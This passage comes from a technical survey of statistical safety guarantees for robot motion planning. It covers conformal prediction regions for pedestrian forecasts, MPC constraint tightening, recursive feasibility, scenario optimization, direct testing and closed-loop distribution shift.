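where the scalings α₁, …, α_T are positive constants chosen in advance. One use of the quantile rule gives a threshold C with P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − ε. The largest scaled error is at most C exactly when all of them are. The pedestrian therefore stays within C/α_τ of the forecast at every step τ with probability at least 1 − ε, and the proof does not need a union bound.

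The table compares the two methods for ε = 0.05 and T = 20.

| | Split over the steps | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Level of each threshold | 99.75% | 95% |
| Score selected when N = 2,000 | 1,996th | 1,901st |
| Smallest N for a finite radius, marginal | 399 | 19 |
| Smallest N, data-conditional with β = 1% | 3,037 | 90 |

In the last row, the split divides β by 20 as well, because unlucky data could make any of the 20 thresholds too low. The gap widens with more pedestrians because, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, the split must also divide ε among the agents, while the single score takes its maximum over agents as well as steps. For three pedestrians and 50 steps, the split needs at least 2,999 recordings and the single score still needs 19.

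The reduction in radius depends on how strongly failures cluster. Suppose the errors at all 20 steps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each direction, and there is plenty of data. The split gives a radius of 0.69 metres. The single score also gives 0.69 metres if the errors at different steps are independent, but 0.49 metres if each walk's error is the same size at every step. Real walks fall between these extremes, and the single score adapts to them without a model of the dependence between steps.

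### Choosing the scalings

Any positive scalings give a valid guarantee, but poorly chosen ones make some prediction regions larger than necessary. If every α equals 1, the radius is the same at every step. If forecasts made at departure can miss by three metres at the end of the mission, the robot would have to plan a three-metre margin for the first step too, when the pedestrian has hardly moved.

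Yu and colleagues divide the error at each step by the largest error the predictor made at that step on its training data. A step with errors ten times larger then gets a radius about ten times larger. The largest errors may come from the training data or a separate set of walks, but again not from the calibration walks.

The scalings can also be optimized. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) choose them to minimize the threshold C on a second set of walks, subject to α₁ + … + α_T = 1, which prevents the program from setting every α to zero. They prove that if none of the recorded errors is zero, the optimal scalings are all positive, so every radius is finite.

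The maximum inside each score and the quantile in the objective are awkward for a solver. Cleaveland and colleagues first encode the maximum with binary variables that mark the step with the largest scaled error. They express the quantile as the solution of a small linear program, which they replace with its optimality conditions. These conditions contain pairs of quantities in which at least one must be zero, so the whole problem becomes a linear complementarity program. The binary variables can be dropped without changing the optimal value.

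The objective affects which steps get tighter regions. The radius at step τ is r_τ = C/α_τ, and the scalings α_τ add up to one, so C equals 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T). Minimizing C therefore maximizes the sum of the reciprocals of the radii. Shrinking a radius from 10 centimetres to 9 raises that sum more than shrinking another from one metre to half a metre. Radii are usually smaller at the early steps, so the program favours tight regions there, though the robot may be short of space at other steps.

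In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues compared all three methods on simulated pedestrians, with T = 20, ε = 0.05 and 596 calibration walks. With this many walks, the split has to use the largest of the 596 errors at every step. Over 500 repetitions, its regions contained the whole path 99.4% of the time on average. Both versions of the single score averaged 94.6%, slightly below the 95% target, which could happen if the repetitions drew on the same pool of recordings. The optimized scalings gave the smallest regions but took 0.083 seconds to compute, about 500 times as long as the simple rule. In a building-temperature problem, Yu and colleagues found that the optimized scalings took 2.82 seconds and the simple rule 0.007, and that the two gave regions of similar shape. They warn that the optimization problem is not convex, so a solver may miss the best scalings. Since the engineer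 computes the scalings only once, the extra time matters only when T or the number of agents is large.

### From a region to a constraint

The planner needs a condition on the robot's position that keeps the robot safe wherever the pedestrian is in the region. Let c(x, y) be a function that is at least zero when a robot at x is safe from a pedestrian at y. For the half-metre rule, c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of c in y, so moving the pedestrian by some distance changes c by at most L times that distance. For the half-metre rule, L = 1 by the triangle inequality.

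With a forecast ŷ and a region of radius C around it, Lindemann and colleagues impose the tightened constraint

c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C.

If the true position Y is inside the region, then

c(x, Y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L‖Y − ŷ‖ ≥ L·C − L·C = 0,

so the robot is safe. With a radius of 0.49 metres, it has to plan to stay 0.99 metres from the forecast position.

When c measures distance and the region is a disc, this margin is exact, because the nearest point of the disc is C closer than its centre. For other constraints the margin can be larger than necessary, since L is set by the direction in which c changes fastest, even if the region hardly extends that way. The planner can instead require the smallest value of c over the region to be at least zero, but this puts one optimization problem inside another. Yu and colleagues replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, which adds non-convex constraints.

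The region can also be asymmetric. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses quantile intervals to make the controller less conservative.

The 2023 paper lists c being convex in the robot's position among the conditions that make the resulting planning problem convex. In fact c should be concave, because the positions with c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C then form a convex set. Distance from a point is convex, and it keeps the robot outside a disc, a region that is not convex. The planner for the square therefore uses a local solver. This does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the theorems below require the plan only to satisfy the constraints, not to be optimal.

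### One plan for the whole mission

For the open-loop theorem, the robot knows its own dynamics exactly and plans all T steps at departure. It uses regions that satisfy

P( ‖Y_τ − Ŷ(τ|0)‖ ≤ C(τ|0) for all τ = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − ε,

from either the split or the single score. If the planning problem has a solution at departure, and the robot's movements do not change the distribution of Y, then following that plan keeps c(x_τ, Y_τ) ≥ 0 at every step with probability at least 1 − ε.

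The plan satisfies c(x_τ, Ŷ(τ|0)) ≥ L·C(τ|0) at every τ, so the inequality from the previous subsection gives c(x_τ, Y_τ) ≥ 0 at every τ whenever all the regions contain the pedestrian. All the regions contain the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − ε, so c(x_τ, Y_τ) ≥ 0 holds at every τ with at least that probability.

The coverage event depends only on the pedestrian and the forecasts, not on the robot's path. The planner can therefore choose any path, using any objective and any number of decision variables, without changing the coverage probability. This holds only if the pedestrian does not react to the robot.

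### A new plan at every step

The closed-loop theorem has the same conclusion but needs different regions:

P( ‖Y_{t+1} − Ŷ(t+1|t)‖ ≤ C(t+1|t) for all t = 0, …, T − 1 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Each of these T regions is for a forecast made one step earlier. At each step t, MPC plans H steps ahead with the tightened constraints. If the planning problem has a solution at every step and the pedestrian does not react, the whole mission is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

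To prove this, we consider any step t. The plan made at t satisfies c(x_{t+1}, Ŷ(t+1|t)) ≥ L·C(t+1|t), and the robot actually reaches x_{t+1} because it applies the plan's first input. If the pedestrian is inside the one-step region, then c(x_{t+1}, Y_{t+1}) ≥ 0. With probability at least 1 − ε, the pedestrian is inside the one-step region at every one of the T steps, so the constraint holds at all of them.

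The controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so the proof does not use the regions for two or more steps ahead. The theorem holds even for H = 1. But a robot that looks only one step ahead may drive into a corner between two pedestrians and find no safe input, which violates the assumption that a solution exists. The later constraints help the robot avoid such corners.

The engineer therefore has some freedom in setting the margins. By the time the robot reaches step τ, it will have a forecast only one step old, so the survey suggests using the one-step radius C(τ|τ−1) throughout the plan instead of the larger C(τ|t), and shows that the theorem still holds. The smaller margins let the robot take more direct routes, but may also lead it towards gaps that later turn out to be closed. The change can therefore raise or lower the chance that every planning problem has a solution.

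The one-step errors are also similar in size throughout the mission, so the choice of scalings matters less than for a plan made at departure.

### Two conditions the calibration data cannot check

The theorem assumes that the planning problem can be solved at every step of the mission. If it sometimes cannot, the total risk is at most ε plus the probability of meeting an unsolvable problem, because the robot is safe whenever the prediction regions contain the true trajectories and every problem is solvable. Calibration bounds only the first term, since the second depends on the robot, the goal and the crowd. The ε bound may also fail if an engineer counts only the missions in which planning succeeded throughout. If those are 80% of missions and ε is 5%, their risk could be as high as 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%, because all the bad forecasts may occur in them.

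Newer theorems also assume that the MPC problem has a solution at every step. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges the regions so that they stay valid in environments that differ from the calibration data, and uses them in MPC, but its closed-loop guarantee still depends on this assumption.

The other condition is that agents do not react to the robot. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this holds approximately when the robot is a cautious car that keeps its distance, since pedestrians then have little reason to change course. One cannot confirm this from the recordings if nobody in them encountered the robot.

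### The first experiments

The 2023 paper tested the method in two simulations. In the first, three pedestrians moved according to ORCA, a standard set of rules for mutual collision avoidance. The predictor was a Social-LSTM trained on 2,000 trajectories, and calibration used another 2,000. The mission lasted 20 steps of 1/8 second each, with ε = 0.05 split over the steps.

The regions computed at departure contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%. The target was 95%, so most of the allowed risk went unused. Both controllers minimized the sum of squared speeds while reaching a goal. Over the 500 test trajectories, this sum averaged 414 for the open-loop controller and 367.1 for the closed-loop one, a reduction of 11%. With the closed-loop controller, the robot could take a more direct path because each new forecast came with smaller regions for the steps ahead.

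The second test put a car at a crossing with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with two planning steps per second and a five-second horizon. The open-loop problem had no solution because forecasts for the end of the run were too uncertain. The closed-loop controller broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. The one-step prediction regions contained the pedestrians' actual positions 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

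This controller differed from the one in the theorem in several ways:

- **Mission length.** The run had 60 steps, but calibration used ε/30 because recordings were scarce. The union bound over 60 steps then gives a risk of 10%, not 5%. The 1,500 calibration trajectories would in fact have been enough for ε/60, but each radius would have been the largest recorded error.
- **Smallest radius.** The radius for a given number of steps ahead varied slightly over the run. The controller used the smallest value throughout, so its regions were too small at other times. The largest value would have kept the guarantee.
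- **Slack variables.** The planning model did not match the simulated car exactly, so the controller treated the tightened constraint as a soft one to make sure that a solution always existed. A plan that violates it may enter the region.

The result is encouraging for this controller, but it does not test the theorem. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4.7% at 95% confidence. In both simulations, the pedestrians followed trajectories generated beforehand, so they could not react to the controller.

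### Keeping the problem solvable

In ordinary MPC, engineers prove recursive feasibility by reusing the previous plan. After the first input, the rest of that plan still satisfies the constraints, and a suitable condition on its final state allows the controller to add one more step. Changing forecasts break this argument, as newly drawn scenarios do. For example, the robot may plan at step 0 to stop at a point outside the pedestrian's predicted region, but a new forecast at step 2 may move the region over that point. The old plan then violates the new constraints, and the robot may have no other way to reach the goal in time.

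Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve this by keeping the old regions. Their controller always plans to the end of the mission, so its horizon shrinks by one at each step. At step t, it accepts a planned position x for step τ if

c(x, Ŷ(τ|s)) ≥ L·C(τ|s) for at least one s = 0, …, t.

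The position must be safe according to at least one forecast, current or earlier. One is enough because, with probability at least 1 − ε, every region computed for step τ contains the pedestrian.

Recursive feasibility follows because each new forecast adds an alternative and removes none, so the set of accepted positions can only grow. The robot's dynamics are deterministic, so the first input moves it exactly to the planned position. The remaining planned inputs satisfied the old constraints, so they also satisfy the new ones. By induction, if the problem has a solution at departure, it is certain to have one at every step, even in missions where the prediction regions fail.

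The safety proof now uses forecasts made any number of steps ahead, so one-step regions are no longer enough. The regions must hold simultaneously for every pair of forecast time and target time, which is 210 pairs for T = 20. Splitting ε = 0.05 equally among them would require at least 4,199 calibration trajectories. Stamouli and colleagues use a single score over all pairs, scaled by the largest training errors, which could work with as few as 19 trajectories.

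They tested the method with three simulated pedestrians, 610 calibration trajectories and ε = 0.1. The regions contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the split, and were smaller in one example. Even 97.3% is surprisingly high, because a single score calibrated at 90% should cover close to 90% of new trajectories, and with these sample sizes chance would rarely add more than about three percentage points. The test trajectories may have been easier to predict than the calibration ones. In one simulated mission, the goal was blocked at step 2 for the earlier controller of Lindemann and colleagues, which left it with no solution, while the new controller reached the goal.

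The method needs a complete plan at departure, made with the same kind of long-range forecasts that the open-loop controller uses. No such plan existed in the CARLA test, so the guarantee could not have taken effect. The method best suits short missions, or missions in which the robot can always wait somewhere out of the way.

The other weakness appears when forecasts conflict. Suppose the pedestrian turns round, and the new forecast's unsafe area does not overlap with the old one's. Every position then lies outside at least one of the two areas, so the controller accepts all positions and in effect ignores the pedestrian at that step. This can happen only if one of the prediction regions has failed, and the guarantee already includes such failures in ε. But the robot would be disregarding its most recent information in exactly the missions where the conflict is evidence of a failure. A designer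 could make the robot switch to the newest forecast in such cases, though the controller would then lose recursive feasibility.

With a fixed horizon, the last step of each new plan has no predecessor to reuse, and the 2024 survey describes solving this fully as an open problem. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility in a setting where a random disturbance acts on the system itself and the constraints do not depend on new forecasts. The engineer calibrates regions for the deviation from a nominal path, which fixes the tightened constraints for all steps in advance. The controller continues the nominal path from its previous plan instead of restarting it from the measured state. The old plan, extended by one step of a simple terminal controller, then always satisfies the next problem's constraints. If the first problem has a solution,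 the actual system meets its constraints jointly over time with the required probability. Near the end of the mission, the plan extends past the last calibrated step, so the engineer must calibrate for H extra steps, stop early or shorten the horizon.

### Tasks that depend on the past

Some requirements cannot be checked one step at a time. Yu and colleagues consider tasks written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "within the first four minutes, begin a full hour in which the hall stays within 5°C of both meeting rooms". People in the meeting rooms control their own thermostats, so the controller has to forecast the temperatures of those rooms.

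Past states now affect whether a solution exists. If a room's temperature leaves its region and the difference exceeds 5°C in the middle of the hour, no later input can satisfy the task. Keeping the old regions therefore guarantees recursive feasibility only with probability at least 1 − ε, on the same event that guarantees success.

With ε = 0.15, the problem had a solution at the start in 999 of 1,000 simulated runs and stayed solvable in 986. The closed-loop controller completed the task in 98.7% of the 999 runs, compared with 95.5% for an open-loop plan. Each closed-loop run took 5.9 seconds of computation, compared with 0.15 for the open-loop plan. A second version, which maximized the margin by which the task succeeded, took 147 seconds and completed the task less often than its open-loop counterpart (96.4% against 100%). Yu and colleagues attribute this to the non-convex problem and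 the solver's performance. These computation times are short enough for a heating controller with two minutes between steps, but too long for a robot among pedestrians.

### Correcting a reinforcement-learning policy

Many robots use a policy trained by reinforcement learning instead of planning with MPC. The policy is a neural network that has learned through trial and error to turn observations directly into control inputs. It reacts quickly but comes with no bound on its collision rate. A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and modifies its control inputs only when necessary.

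Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, trained a second network to do this. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. Forecast the other agents' positions for the next H = 7 steps, and look up the conformal radius for each step.
2. Simulate the policy over those steps, as though the forecasts were correct, to get its intended path.
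3. Pass the forecasts, radii and intended path to the filter network, which outputs seven corrected inputs.
4. Apply the first corrected input and start again.

The filter's training loss penalizes the squared distance between the corrected and intended paths, which keeps the changes small. It also penalizes any position closer to a forecast than the safe distance plus the conformal radius.

Strawn and colleagues tested the filter with GA3C-CADRL, a published collision-avoidance policy. In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8. The average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for a filter trained with Gaussian margins. When ORCA, which was already cautious, controlled the robot, the conformal filter reduced collisions from 3 to 2 and timeouts from 27 to 15.

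The conformal guarantee does not explain why the collision rate of 1% equals the chosen ε = 0.01. The paper's algorithm divides ε by T = 80 steps, which requires at least 7,999 calibration trajectories for a finite radius. The paper reports finite radii with only 1,000 trajectories, so the experiment must have used a lower confidence level than the algorithm specifies.

More data alone would not restore the guarantee, because the training loss only penalizes violations of the safety constraint. A trained network can output a path that enters a region, whereas MPC rejects such a path or finds no solution. The engineer could check the output after the filter, since comparing seven positions with the forecasts takes almost no time. If the check fails, the robot would need a safe alternative input, and the closed-loop theorem applies only if such an input exists at every step.

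The simulated agents also steered around the robot, contrary to the theorem's assumption. To check for an effect, Strawn and colleagues grouped test trajectories by how close the agents came to one another. The forecast errors had nearly the same distribution in the three closest groups and a slightly different one in the most distant group, which contained fewer trajectories. This suggests that close encounters did not make these agents harder to predict, but it does not show how they would respond to a controller that behaved differently from the agents in the calibration data.

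## How the scenario and conformal guarantees are related

The conformal radius in the robot's MPC constraints is also the solution of a scenario program with one decision variable. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos use this fact to derive the conformal guarantee from scenario theory, and they also derive a scenario bound from conformal prediction. The two methods require different amounts of data when there is more than one decision variable.

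### A conformal threshold as a scenario program

Take the N calibration scores, remove the r largest, and solve

minimize q subject to q ≥ Rᵢ for each of the N − r remaining scores.

The solution is the largest remaining score. The conformal rule selects the p-th smallest score with p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, so it solves this program with r = N − p. For 99 walks and ε = 5%, r is 4.

Removing the largest score, solving again and repeating is the cascade of removals described earlier, so the bound needs no extra factor. In a cascade with d variables, the expected violation is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). Here d = 1 and, if no two scores are equal, the bound is exact:

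E[V] = (r + 1)/(N + 1).

Substituting r = N − p gives a mean violation probability over calibration sets of ⌊ε(N + 1)⌋/(N + 1), which is at most ε. This mean is the probability that a new score exceeds the threshold when both the score and the threshold are random, so the bound is the marginal conformal guarantee. With 99 walks, the mean is 5/100.

The scenario theory also gives the whole distribution. For i.i.d. scores from a continuous distribution, V follows a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and N − r, so

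P( V > ε ) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, r.

This matches the Beta law for coverage, and the engineer can use it to find how many scores may be removed for a chosen β. In the earlier example with 1,000 walks, removing 49 scores gives the marginal threshold, and removing 34 gives the exact data-conditional threshold.

Because the two guarantees are equivalent, the exact sum above allows either method to remove 15 of 1,047 samples when ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁹. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026), which bounds the set of states that a system can reach, concludes that conformal prediction needs more data for a data-conditional guarantee. In one of its tests, with the same values, the scenario program removed 6 samples, while the conformal rule for this ε removes 51. These counts differ because the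 6 came from an approximate formula and the conformal rule was the marginal one.

### From a score to the scenario bound

For the other direction, O'Sullivan and colleagues add the new walk to the N samples, solve the scenario program with all N + 1, and score each walk by the value of its constraint at the resulting plan, f(θ*, δ⁽ⁱ⁾). The order of the walks does not affect the solution, so the scores are exchangeable.

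Suppose the program is fully supported. Exactly d walks then determine the plan. These support constraints score zero, and all the other walks have negative scores. If the plan based on the first N walks is safe for the new one, adding the new walk leaves the plan unchanged, and at least d walks score higher than the new walk. If that plan is unsafe for the new walk, the new walk becomes one of the d support constraints and ties for the highest score. The plan is therefore unsafe for the new walk only if that walk is one of the d highest-scoring among N + 1. This has probability d/(N + 1), which is the scenario bound on the average violation.

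The paper's general assumptions include that all scores are distinct, but when d is greater than 1, d scores are tied at zero. The proof still holds because the rank argument stays valid when ties count against the new walk. But the proof covers only fully supported programs, and it gives the average violation, not its distribution.

Calafiore extends the argument to programs with removed samples. A new walk can break the plan only if, when added to the sample, it would be one of the r walks that the rule removes or one of the walks that determine the plan. If at most ζ walks determine the plan, the average violation is at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1). For the passage robot with ten variables and five removals, 299 walks keep the average risk at or below 5%. The proof does not require convexity, but it assumes that leaving out any other walk would not change the plan. A rule that searches for the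 five most helpful deletions may not satisfy this assumption.

### The price of choosing more than one number

Conformal prediction certifies a single threshold for a score that the engineer fixed beforehand. The scenario approach certifies d variables optimized on the same samples used to certify them, and the number of samples required grows with d.

Region shapes illustrate the difference. Suppose an engineer has 19 calibration walks and wants a separate radius for each of ten steps. The single-score method needs a scaling for each step, so the engineer divides each error by the largest one recorded at that step in the same 19 walks. The highest score is then exactly 1, and the conformal rule for ε = 5% selects it, so each radius equals the largest recorded error at its step. If errors at different steps are independent, a new walk stays within any one radius with probability 19/20. It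 stays within all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, rather than the 95% the engineer would have claimed.

The rank argument fails because the scalings depend on the 19 walks but not on the new one. Taking the scalings from 19 other walks restores the 95% guarantee but requires 38 walks in total. The threshold will usually be above 1, which enlarges all ten regions.

Alternatively, the engineer can keep the radii and treat them as ten decision variables. The scenario bound on the average failure probability is then 10/20, or 50%, which is consistent with the actual 40%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 199 walks.

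Optimizing a controller on the calibration data causes the same problem. If the passage robot chooses ten speeds that are safe for all 19 walks, its success on those walks is weak evidence that the speeds will be safe for the next one. Planning around an already calibrated region, as in the MPC theorems, avoids this because the region's coverage does not depend on the plan.

Lindemann and colleagues describe a method that optimizes a decision on one set of samples, using an empirical quantile in place of the chance constraint, and then calibrates the result on a second set. The engineer learns the certified risk only after solving the problem, and it may exceed the target. But the method also handles non-convex problems, and experiments suggest that it needs fewer samples than scenario optimization.

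### Choosing among finished candidates

Picking the best of a few predictors reduces coverage less than fitting ten radii does, but it still invalidates the guarantee. Suppose ten predictors are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the engineer keeps the one with the smallest conformal radius. With 19 calibration walks and a 95% target, average coverage falls to 86%. With 999 walks, it falls only to about 94%, because the radii vary less by chance.

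*Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) compares two ways of choosing a region. "Efficiency first" returns the narrowest region directly. "Validity first" uses one part of the data to choose a region and another to recompute it, which restores the full guarantee. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a stability-based selection method that preserves coverage. An engineer can also combine the candidate regions by majority vote and, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, use a small amount of extra data to calibrate how many votes a position needs to be included.

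If the list of candidates is fixed in advance, the engineer can avoid another split by dividing β among them. The probability that all the regions are valid is then at least 1 − β, so the engineer can safely choose any of them. For ten candidates, ε = 5% and β = 1%, this raises the minimum number of walks from 90 to 135.

Calafiore's experiments show how much such a choice can reduce confidence. He divides a 22% risk budget among four prediction steps in three ways, each certified with 91% to 93% confidence. A simple planner can apply an average input of 0.35 when later steps are allowed more risk, compared with 0.24 when they are allowed less. An engineer who tried all three divisions on one calibration set and kept the one that gave the largest input could claim only 76% confidence.

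The failure probability ε must also be fixed before seeing the data. Suppose the 95% region blocks the robot's path, and the engineer chooses the highest level that lets it through. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that the usual guarantee is then invalid, and replaces it with bounds that hold for every level at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one such bound. With 1,000 walks and 99% confidence, the true coverage of every radius is at least the share of recorded errors inside it minus 4.8 percentage points. A radius that contains 97% of the errors therefore has coverage of at least 92.2%, even if the engineer chose it after seeing the data.

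### Zono-conformal prediction

In *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025) fit a region's shape and size on a single data set and certify the result with scenario theory. The regions are zonotopes, which are flat-sided convex shapes symmetric about their centre, such as parallelograms. A zonotope can be long in one direction and narrow in another, so it can follow correlations between outputs that an axis-aligned box would miss.

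The method takes a trained neural network and adds an uncertain term to each output and to a random selection of the network's internal biases. It approximates the effect of each term as linear. A linear program then chooses a width for every term to make the regions as small as possible overall while keeping each calibration outcome inside its region. The effect of a bias depends on the input, so the shape of the regions changes with it.

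Each width is a decision variable. In the experiments, a network with two outputs has 15 widths, while the conformal method used for comparison has one threshold per output. The table shows the smallest ε that each method can certify with 90% confidence without removing any samples.

| Calibration points | Conformal, 2 thresholds | Zono-conformal, 15 widths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
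| 77 | 5.0% | 25.1% |

On test data, the zonotopes were generally smaller than the conformal boxes and contained a similar share of outcomes. The advantage was greatest when outputs were strongly correlated, as in forecasts of solar power for each of the next four hours. Lützow and colleagues attribute the weaker certificates to the greater risk of overfitting.

The ranking can reverse when the methods remove outliers. In a problem with eight outputs, the conformal method's certified ε rose to 10.9% when it removed five samples for each threshold, compared with 6.2% for a zonotope method that removed five samples in total.

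Splitting a small data set would give a much better certificate. With 77 points, the engineer could fit the zonotopes' shape on 38 and use the other 39 to choose one overall scale. Setting the scale to the largest value needed by any of the 39 would certify 5.7% instead of 25.1%, although the regions might grow. Fitting everything together makes more sense when data are plentiful or a small region matters more than a strong certificate.

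### Testing the finished controller

The simplest way to certify the finished controller is to run it in M new, independent episodes and count the failures. If its true failure rate is η, it completes all M episodes safely with probability (1 − η)ᴹ. For η = 5% and M = 59, this probability is 4.8%. So if 59 episodes pass without a failure, the failure rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a bound of 1% requires 299 episodes without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

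With k failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of η that solves

Σ C(M, i) ηⁱ (1 − η)ᴹ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, …, k.

Certifying a failure probability of at most 5% takes 59 episodes if none fail and 93 if one fails. In *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, Shang and You (2019) give an example with 10 failures in 100 tests and β = 10⁻⁶, for which the bound is 30.5%, compared with 36.3% from a simpler Chernoff bound.

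This is the same formula as for a conformal threshold with r = k removed scores. However, in conformal prediction the engineer fixes r and the data then determine the threshold, while in a direct test k is the number of failures observed with a fixed controller. It is therefore a mistake to count the failures first and then use that number as r in the conformal theorem. Dietrich and colleagues and O'Sullivan and colleagues both find this mistake in a 2024 method for verifying neural networks.

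Dietrich and colleagues correct the conformal argument by dividing β among all possible values of k, which gives a weaker result than a direct test. For an oscillator with 1,500 test samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the average certified error was 2.8% with the corrected conformal argument and 2.3% with the direct test. With 15,000 samples, the errors were 0.84% and 0.73%. The conformal result is weaker only when the engineer has not fixed r in advance.

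The number of episodes must also be fixed in advance. Suppose an engineer runs 59 episodes and, after a single failure, extends the test to 93. A controller with a true failure rate of 5% then passes 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%. If the engineer instead tests twenty controllers whose failure rates are all just above 5%, the chance that at least one completes 59 episodes without a failure is about 63%. Dividing β by twenty corrects this and raises the requirement to 117 episodes for each controller. Shang and You likewise warn that their guarantee applies to one round of design and validation, and that the designer must not repeat the validation until the result is satisfactory.

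They also combine a direct test with the wait-and-judge bound. Suppose three of the 643 design walks limit the passage robot's plan, and the plan is then safe for 270 new walks. With β = 10⁻⁶, the wait-and-judge bound, which counts these three support constraints, certifies a risk of at most 3.8%. The test alone certifies at most 5.0%, and the combined bound certifies at most 2.5%.

### When to use each method

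The table compares the methods at ε = 5%.

| | Conformal prediction | Scenario optimization | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fixed predictor and score, calibration data | Cost, constraint, samples | Finished controller, new episodes |
| Assumptions about the data | Exchangeable, or i.i.d. if data-conditional | i.i.d. | i.i.d. episodes |
| Other assumptions | None about the predictor's accuracy | Convex program with a unique solution, or a limit on its complexity | No changes to the controller after the test |
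| Samples for an average guarantee | 19 | 199 for d = 10 | Not applicable |
| Samples for β = 1% | 90 | 371 for d = 10 | 90 without a failure |
| What the guarantee covers | The region contains the next outcome | The chosen decision satisfies the constraint | The controller's failure rate in the tested conditions |

Conformal prediction suits a robot that already has a predictor and must replan among moving people. It needs few recordings, and the planner can be non-convex because the guarantee concerns only the forecast errors. But the robot must avoid the whole prediction region, including parts that no recorded pedestrian entered.

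The scenario approach is preferable when the engineer can solve the program reliably and the decision either has few variables or is determined by few samples. The plan then depends directly on the recorded outcomes rather than on a region of fixed shape. A simulator can supply the extra samples that a larger d requires, provided that they follow the real distribution.

A direct test is usually the best final check if episodes are easy to run and failures do no harm. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) finds that such tests can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to certify a reachable set. A direct test also covers solver failures, soft constraints and errors in the robot's own model, which a conformal region for pedestrians leaves out. But it does not produce a plan or a safety margin, and if the controller fails, the engineer needs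 new episodes to test the next version.

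## How feedback breaks independence and exchangeability

Conformal prediction, scenario optimization and direct tests all require data from the same distribution as the robot's future missions. A controller can break this requirement because its inputs affect which states the robot reaches, how people respond and what the next recordings contain. The resulting difference between calibration and operating data is called closed-loop distribution shift.

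The two main proofs use the assumption in different places. The conformal proof assumes that all N + 1 ranks of the new score are equally likely. The scenario proof uses independence to get the factor (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ, the chance that m − d further walks all satisfy a plan with violation probability α. It also needs identical distributions, so that every group of d walks is equally likely to determine the plan. If the distribution changes after sampling, the conformal proof's assumption about ranks becomes false. The scenario proof remains valid because the future mission enters it only through the definition of the violation probability, but its conclusion applies to the old distribution.

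### Time steps counted as samples

Ten recorded walks of 50 steps give 500 forecast errors, but using N = 500 in the formulas can understate the risk because errors within a walk may be dependent. Suppose the error stays the same size throughout each walk. At ε = 5%, the conformal rule selects the 476th smallest error, which comes from the worst of the ten walks. The error in a new walk exceeds it with probability 1/11, or 9.1%.

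The data-conditional claim is much further off. With 500 independent scores, the engineer could discard more than a dozen of the largest and still be 99% confident that the risk is at most 5%. Here the discarded scores all come from the worst walk, so the threshold stays the same. Its true risk exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the confidence is only about 40%.

The rank step fails because the errors are not exchangeable. Swapping the new walk's error with one from a recorded walk would break up a run of 50 equal values. In a scenario program, the factor (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ is not valid, because a plan that is safe at one step of a walk is probably safe at the next. This is why Zieglmeier and colleagues' controller leaves gaps between the errors it stores.

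Treating each whole walk as one sample avoids the problem but leaves only ten samples. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) offers an alternative to scenario methods for trajectories with dependence over time. It uses the data to construct a control barrier certificate, a function that bounds the probability of leaving a safe set.

### States missing from the calibration data

So far, we have assumed that the robot's dynamics are known exactly. Now suppose that a neural network predicts its motion, and the engineer calibrates a 95% region for the network's one-step error while a cautious controller drives. To avoid dependence between samples, the engineer uses one randomly chosen step from each of many runs. Sharp turns make up 2% of steps. The error leaves the region in 54% of sharp turns and 4% of other steps, which gives the intended overall rate of 5%.

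A faster controller then makes sharp turns in 20% of steps. The network and the region stay the same, but the error leaves the region in 14% of steps. The new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank, because large errors have become more common. A scenario program based on the same recordings would still bound the risk correctly for the cautious controller's mix of states.

This is an example of covariate shift, which *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same. An optimizing controller can make the shift worse because MPC selects the control inputs with the lowest predicted cost, and sometimes the predicted cost is low only because the model is wrong.

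Calibration can cause this shift. With a wider margin, the robot takes different routes, where the model may make different errors. In Zieglmeier and colleagues' fixed-buffer test, for example, the scenario controller used errors recorded under ordinary DeePC. Their theorem does not cover this change of controller.

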